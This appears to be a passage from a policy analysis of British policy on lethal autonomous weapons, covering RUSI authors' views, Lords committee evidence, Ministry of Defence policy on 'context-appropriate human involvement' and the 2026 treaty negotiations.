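Walker's objection concerns armies as well as civilians. According to RUSI's summary of Walker's 2021 *RUSI Journal* article, *Leadership Challenges from the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, unsupervised attacks might degrade "the commander's craft". Walker has since written a book on the subject, *War Without Oversight* (2025).

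In evidence to the Lords in June 2023, Walker explained how this could happen. A commander is supposed to produce a particular effect and answer for it. With an autonomous weapon, some of the commander's agency moves into the machine, for example into the software that recognises targets. The commander may formally keep control but no longer understand what the weapon will do. No one can communicate with the weapon after it is launched, so programmers must code the commander's whole intention beforehand, including the context and ambiguity that a human subordinate would pick up. Until a few weeks before the hearing, Walker had co-chaired the London committee of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty.

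Walker asked the peers to imagine sending out several weapons that learn, one behind a hill and another to the flank. A day later, they differ from one another because they have learned from different experiences, and the one behind the hill may have missed a software update. The commander can no longer be sure how any of them will behave.

The example is persuasive for weapons that keep learning after launch, but Moyes, who would ban them, wasn't sure that any weapon in use was so clearly beyond control. A weapon with fixed software would not drift like this, though it could still miss an update. Walker's other technical worries apply more widely. A weapon that reads its sensors constantly needs a lot of computing power, while one that reads them less often may act on old information. An enemy can also learn what the software looks for and disguise a target, in Walker's example by painting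 a tank's turret pink.

Dear would probably reply that commanders already depend on subordinates whose minds they cannot inspect. He told the committee that when officers delegate, they mostly rely on training, set limits and checks on the results rather than on trust, and could do much the same with machines. Payne, however, argued that British commanders can state their aim and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it partly because the subordinates are human and have absorbed the army's culture. A machine might pass all of Dear's checks and still not share the commander's sense of what the mission is for.

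Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill take a third view in RUSI's *Trust in AI* (2022). They think command itself will have to change, and that armed forces need to work out how far to trust AI and prepare their commanders accordingly. Black's evidence suggests why this would be difficult. The officers who will decide what to delegate were promoted for flying aircraft or storming hills, not for understanding AI, he said. Better preparation would help with Walker's worry that commanders can't understand their weapons, but less with his worry about the craft, since officers who rarely supervise an attack may lose the judgement to do it well.

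### The case for a binding duty

The strongest replies to Dear and Pacholska concern more than accountability. The ICRC has long argued that users struggle to predict what an autonomous weapon will strike, and that a machine should not decide whether a person dies. On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). In December, the ICRC's law blog published a post urging a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

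Dear and Pacholska could answer the worry about prediction by pointing to testing and the commander's existing duties. But the ethical objection would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Moyes thinks that reducing people to data points and processing them for death is dehumanising in itself. Dear would probably answer that if the machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human would kill more civilians. They disagree about whether it matters how the decision to kill is made, as well as how many people die, and better software won't settle that. The ethical objection is much weaker for weapons that attack only radars or missiles.

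The German political scientist Frank Sauer argues in *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2020) for a legally binding obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, because he believes the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Payne described a war game by RAND in the United States that illustrates the strategic risk. Teams of people and machines faced each other. Neither side knew how much the other had automated, so each had reason to strike first, and the crisis escalated rapidly. It was only one tabletop exercise, but a commander's duty to protect civilians would have done little to prevent the escalation.

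Dear expected machines to supervise other machines, much as automatic brakes on stock exchanges stop trading errors from spreading. He thought this would keep the risk of escalation roughly where it was. But he pointed out that nobody can impose such brakes on an enemy in war, as a regulator can on traders. States could agree on them by treaty, if they trusted each other to comply. This is a problem for the 2026 article, because automated weapons could push a crisis into war without AGI, and such a crisis falls within the subject that Dear and Pacholska want the UN to discuss.

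Dear and Pacholska's fear of AGI is reasonable. Dear told the peers that a tiger is in a cage because it is less intelligent than people, and that the thing to fear most was "not the bombs but the intelligence". But the UN can discuss AGI without abandoning the talks on LAWS. Their argument depends on one set of talks hindering the other, and RUSI's summary gives no evidence of that.

Dear and Pacholska's objection to talks on decision support is also doubtful. Dear told the committee that commanders' worst ethical failures often come from having too much information to process, and that AI could help. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes nearly the opposite problem in Gaza, where Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could generate huge volumes of targeting data. According to that analysis, both systems could in principle pass a legal review, because the problem is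 mainly how armed forces use them. Dear and Pacholska could fairly reply that this is a failure to obey existing law, which is largely how the analysis describes it. But if a legal review can approve the software without considering how fast people use it, governments still have something to discuss.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) supports part of their case by blaming gaps in accountability on institutions rather than AI. It opposes a general ban on military AI, but also rejects the idea that legal compliance can replace judgement. It warns that AI could become "a kind of moral car wash", in which leaders come to see killing as something the system authorised rather than something they did.

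## What is the UK government's position, and what do RUSI authors make of it?

The British government agrees with Dear and Pacholska that existing law is enough, but it also insists that people stay involved when weapons choose their own targets. In April 2015 the Foreign Office told the Guardian that it saw no need to prohibit LAWS, because IHL already regulated them sufficiently. The government has kept to that view, but in 2022 it rewrote its account of the human role, which critics, including O'Neill and colleagues at RUSI, find too vague. By November 2026 Britain was willing to negotiate an international instrument on the weapons without committing itself to a ban or a binding treaty.

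### The 2022 policy and its critics

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its current policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which appeared alongside the Defence AI Strategy and has an annex on LAWS. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry therefore accepts that Britain might use such weapons, and it does not require a person to choose each target or approve each shot.

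Campaigners saw some progress in this. Earlier British policy had reserved the term "full autonomy" for a system that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No such weapon existed, so Britain could oppose full autonomy without giving anything up. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a statement on the website of the British campaign group Article 36, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the end of that definition. It also welcomed the ministry's acceptance that ethics, as well as law, should determine where to draw the line.

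But the campaigners complained that the new test "could mean almost anything" and amounted to the military telling the public to "leave it to us". They noted that the ministry had left out two things that many states consider necessary for control: limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and an understanding of what will trigger it. The ministry also hadn't addressed whether a machine may automatically fire on people. O'Neill and colleagues likewise object that the ministry didn't define "appropriate". Their criticism is somewhat more persuasive because they don't share the campaign's wish for a broad treaty.

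### The Lords ask for definitions

In December 2023 the Lords committee that had heard Dear and Walker published its report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee accepted that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon, the mission and the setting, according to UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). It still wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, and above all in selecting and attacking targets. It was surprised that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and proposed two. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be much the same as a LAWS. A "partially" autonomous one would make some decisions itself in functions such as identifying and engaging targets.

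The government refused both definitions in February 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this threatened British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. It also feared that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back responsible states while ignoring the rules themselves.

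The ministry also objected that the committee's definition depended on what a weapon could do, so a ban based on it might catch a system whose users never switched on its autonomous functions. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but drafters could fix it by defining a way of operating instead of a type of machine. A weapon's capabilities also matter because a buyer might remove the human step, as O'Neill and colleagues feared.

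The fear that a definition would lead to a ban now looks weaker. In September 2026 the GGE agreed on its characterization of LAWS by consensus, which means Britain did not block it. Two months later, states still couldn't agree to negotiate prohibitions.

### How flexible is the test?

The government's best argument for a flexible test is that one rule would not suit every weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence suggested that a fight at sea, or a fast air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. If a missile is seconds from a ship, the ship could be sunk while its crew waits for a person to approve each shot. The ministry also counts decisions people make throughout a weapon's life as human control, including how engineers test it, how commanders set its limits, and how investigators follow up an attack. It maintained that the duty to achieve lawful and ethical effects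 would stay the same even though these controls would vary.

If the British Army bought the Harpy, the committee would call it fully autonomous, because nobody has to intervene while it circles and dives. The government could point to the human involvement of the engineers who tested it, the lawyers who reviewed it, and the crew who chose the area, the time and the catalogue of signals. It might reasonably decide that this was enough over a desert but too little over a city. An outsider would struggle to check that judgement, because neither the 2022 policy nor the 2024 reply sets a minimum level of human involvement.

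Britain's promise not to build fully autonomous weapons has the same weakness. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the government said it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined them as weapons used "without context-appropriate human involvement", or for which no person is responsible and accountable. If Britain bought the Harpy, it would fall outside this definition as long as the ministry considered the crew's involvement appropriate. The promise therefore excludes only weapons that the ministry would regard as irresponsible, and the ministry is unlikely to regard its own purchases that way.

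The government could keep the test flexible but still require every commander to meet, as a minimum, the rule on time, area and triggers that Moyes proposed to the Lords. A ship's missile defence could meet that rule fairly easily, because it protects a small area against targets that look and move like missiles.

The ministry does have internal checks. It told the Lords that it would review a weapon's legality again if an update materially changed the weapon, which is more than the GGE's 2026 report calls on states to do. It also has an AI ethics panel with outside experts, which had met six times by early 2024. However, one of the ministry's most senior officials chairs the panel, and at that point the ministry had not yet published the minutes. In November 2024 the ministry issued a directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, to turn its principles into working rules. The Cove, the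 Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the directive's standard as "appropriate human oversight", which retains the disputed word "appropriate".

### Pressure to remove the human

Britain's spending on autonomous weapons has meanwhile grown. In June 2025 the government announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems with its Strategic Defence Review, according to the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The review predicted that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing such weapons. An MP asked that month whether regulation was adequate. In a reply recorded by Westminster Brief, Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, said Britain would always comply with IHL and the relevant regulations, but he mentioned no new rules.

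In September 2022, RUSI research fellow Sidharth Kaushal told the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, that armed forces had a strong incentive to use autonomous weapons instead of remotely controlled ones. Russia and other adversaries had worked hard to disrupt the networks that Western forces depend on, he said, so controlling a weapon at long range might become extremely difficult. He acknowledged the ethical objections and took no position on a ban. His statement appears in the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022).

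Kaushal also expected large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, but no immediate revolution. He thought the new systems would mostly support older ones for about ten years, as drones were then finding targets for Ukrainian artillery. Cheap drones became important much sooner. Within two and a half years, Watling and Reynolds were attributing most of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to them. Kaushal's caution about autonomy has held up better, since people were still flying most of those drones.

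By 2026 the incentive he described was influencing ministers. In February the government began a review of the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous military systems. In late May, after a drone industry summit in Latvia, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must always be a human in the loop, but Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported the remarks and added that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional.

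Carns may have meant his two statements as a rule with exceptions, although the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* treats them as contradictory. He insisted that his views fitted government policy, and they largely did. The 2022 policy does not require humans always to choose targets, though Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift such a requirement. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but warned that doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

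The officials who wanted human involvement to be optional were asking for something more radical, which would require the government to change its policy. Under the 2022 test, a person's involvement can end before launch, but a weapon with no appropriate human involvement is not allowed.

An accident that same month showed a danger in Carns's argument. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, perhaps because of jamming. If so, the jamming that makes autonomy attractive can also cause it to fail, and choosing the target carefully before launch would not have prevented the mistake.

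Carns's remarks are better evidence of a debate inside the ministry than of a settled policy. He and the defence secretary, John Healey, had resigned by mid-June, according to techUK (2026), a technology trade association. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and that Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary of the summer.

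The investment continued through these changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets aside more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, including £220 million for armed autonomous drones that will operate alongside Apache helicopters. The ministry also promised policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observed in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI.

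### When the decision is spread across a network

A test for individual weapons may miss a problem with the plan's £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, the people and software that make decisions, and the weapons that strike. One system might find a vehicle, another might rank it as a target, and a third might direct a drone to it, yet each could look like an ordinary tool when examined alone.

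RUSI's Noah Sylvia described this difficulty at a 2025 Westminster roundtable hosted by a parliamentary human rights group and the Stop Killer Robots campaign. According to the campaign's account, republished by UNA-UK, the British United Nations association, Sylvia said that AI and uncrewed vehicles work as parts of an "integrated force", and that decisions may be spread between software on a weapon and data processing in the cloud. This often makes it unclear where autonomy begins and ends.

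This partly supports the government. Its approach covers decisions throughout a system's life, while a definition limited to the weapon could miss software elsewhere that picks the target. But when dozens of people have influenced a system, the ministry can more easily show that humans were involved than that any of them could have stopped a bad attack. By the campaign's account, all the panellists agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target lacks meaningful control. The 2022 policy doesn't settle that case. Sylvia also warned that many commanders have little contact with humanitarian and legal specialists, who are best placed to help them judge what is appropriate.

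Judging the network by its results would be one way around this, and O'Neill and colleagues favour rules on outcomes. Doing so would require good evidence about who was killed, but Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, neither Parliament nor the ministry could tell whether more automated targeting was making attacks safer for civilians.

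### Has Britain stopped opposing a ban?

At the November 2026 conference Britain, like France and Germany, supported negotiations without settling in advance whether the result would be legally binding. Britain could negotiate on those terms and still insist on a document that only explains existing law, so this was not a change from opposing a ban to supporting one.

Britain had taken this approach to the talks before. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that, by their nature, could not be used in line with IHL. The law already forbids using such weapons, so Britain could support the articles and still believe that existing law was enough. That November it joined the consensus for the GGE's mandate, which left open what kind of instrument it would be. In its reply to the Lords, the UK Ministry of Defence did not accept that IHL needed additions,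 and it cited both steps as evidence of British leadership.

The UK's position has shifted somewhat since 2022, when the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign counted Britain among the states refusing to support a mandate for work on a new protocol. The campaign noted at the time that Britain's vague policy contained little to stop the government from joining a process led by others. That now looks perceptive, because the government has never defined lethal autonomous weapons or set a minimum level of human control, and so has few positions to abandon when it enters negotiations.

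The government's recent statements suggest little enthusiasm for a treaty. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence said it aimed to advance norms on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution on military AI, a series of international summits and work with NATO. It mentioned neither a treaty nor the Geneva talks on LAWS, although the Review Conference was less than a month away.

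Mikolaj Firlej wants Britain to be more ambitious. In the RUSI *Newsbrief* article *It is Time for the UK to Regulate AI Use*, Firlej urges the government to follow the US lead, build a shared framework for allies and show moral leadership, according to the public summary. Only RUSI members can read the full article, and the public page is undated, so it is hard to tell which US policy Firlej had in mind.

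One possible model for Britain is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use, a procedure Britain could usefully copy. But its standard for the human role is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO's principles, as The Cove quotes them, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain could probably agree on a framework with these allies quite quickly, since they all already rely on "appropriate", the word that O'Neill and colleagues want defined.
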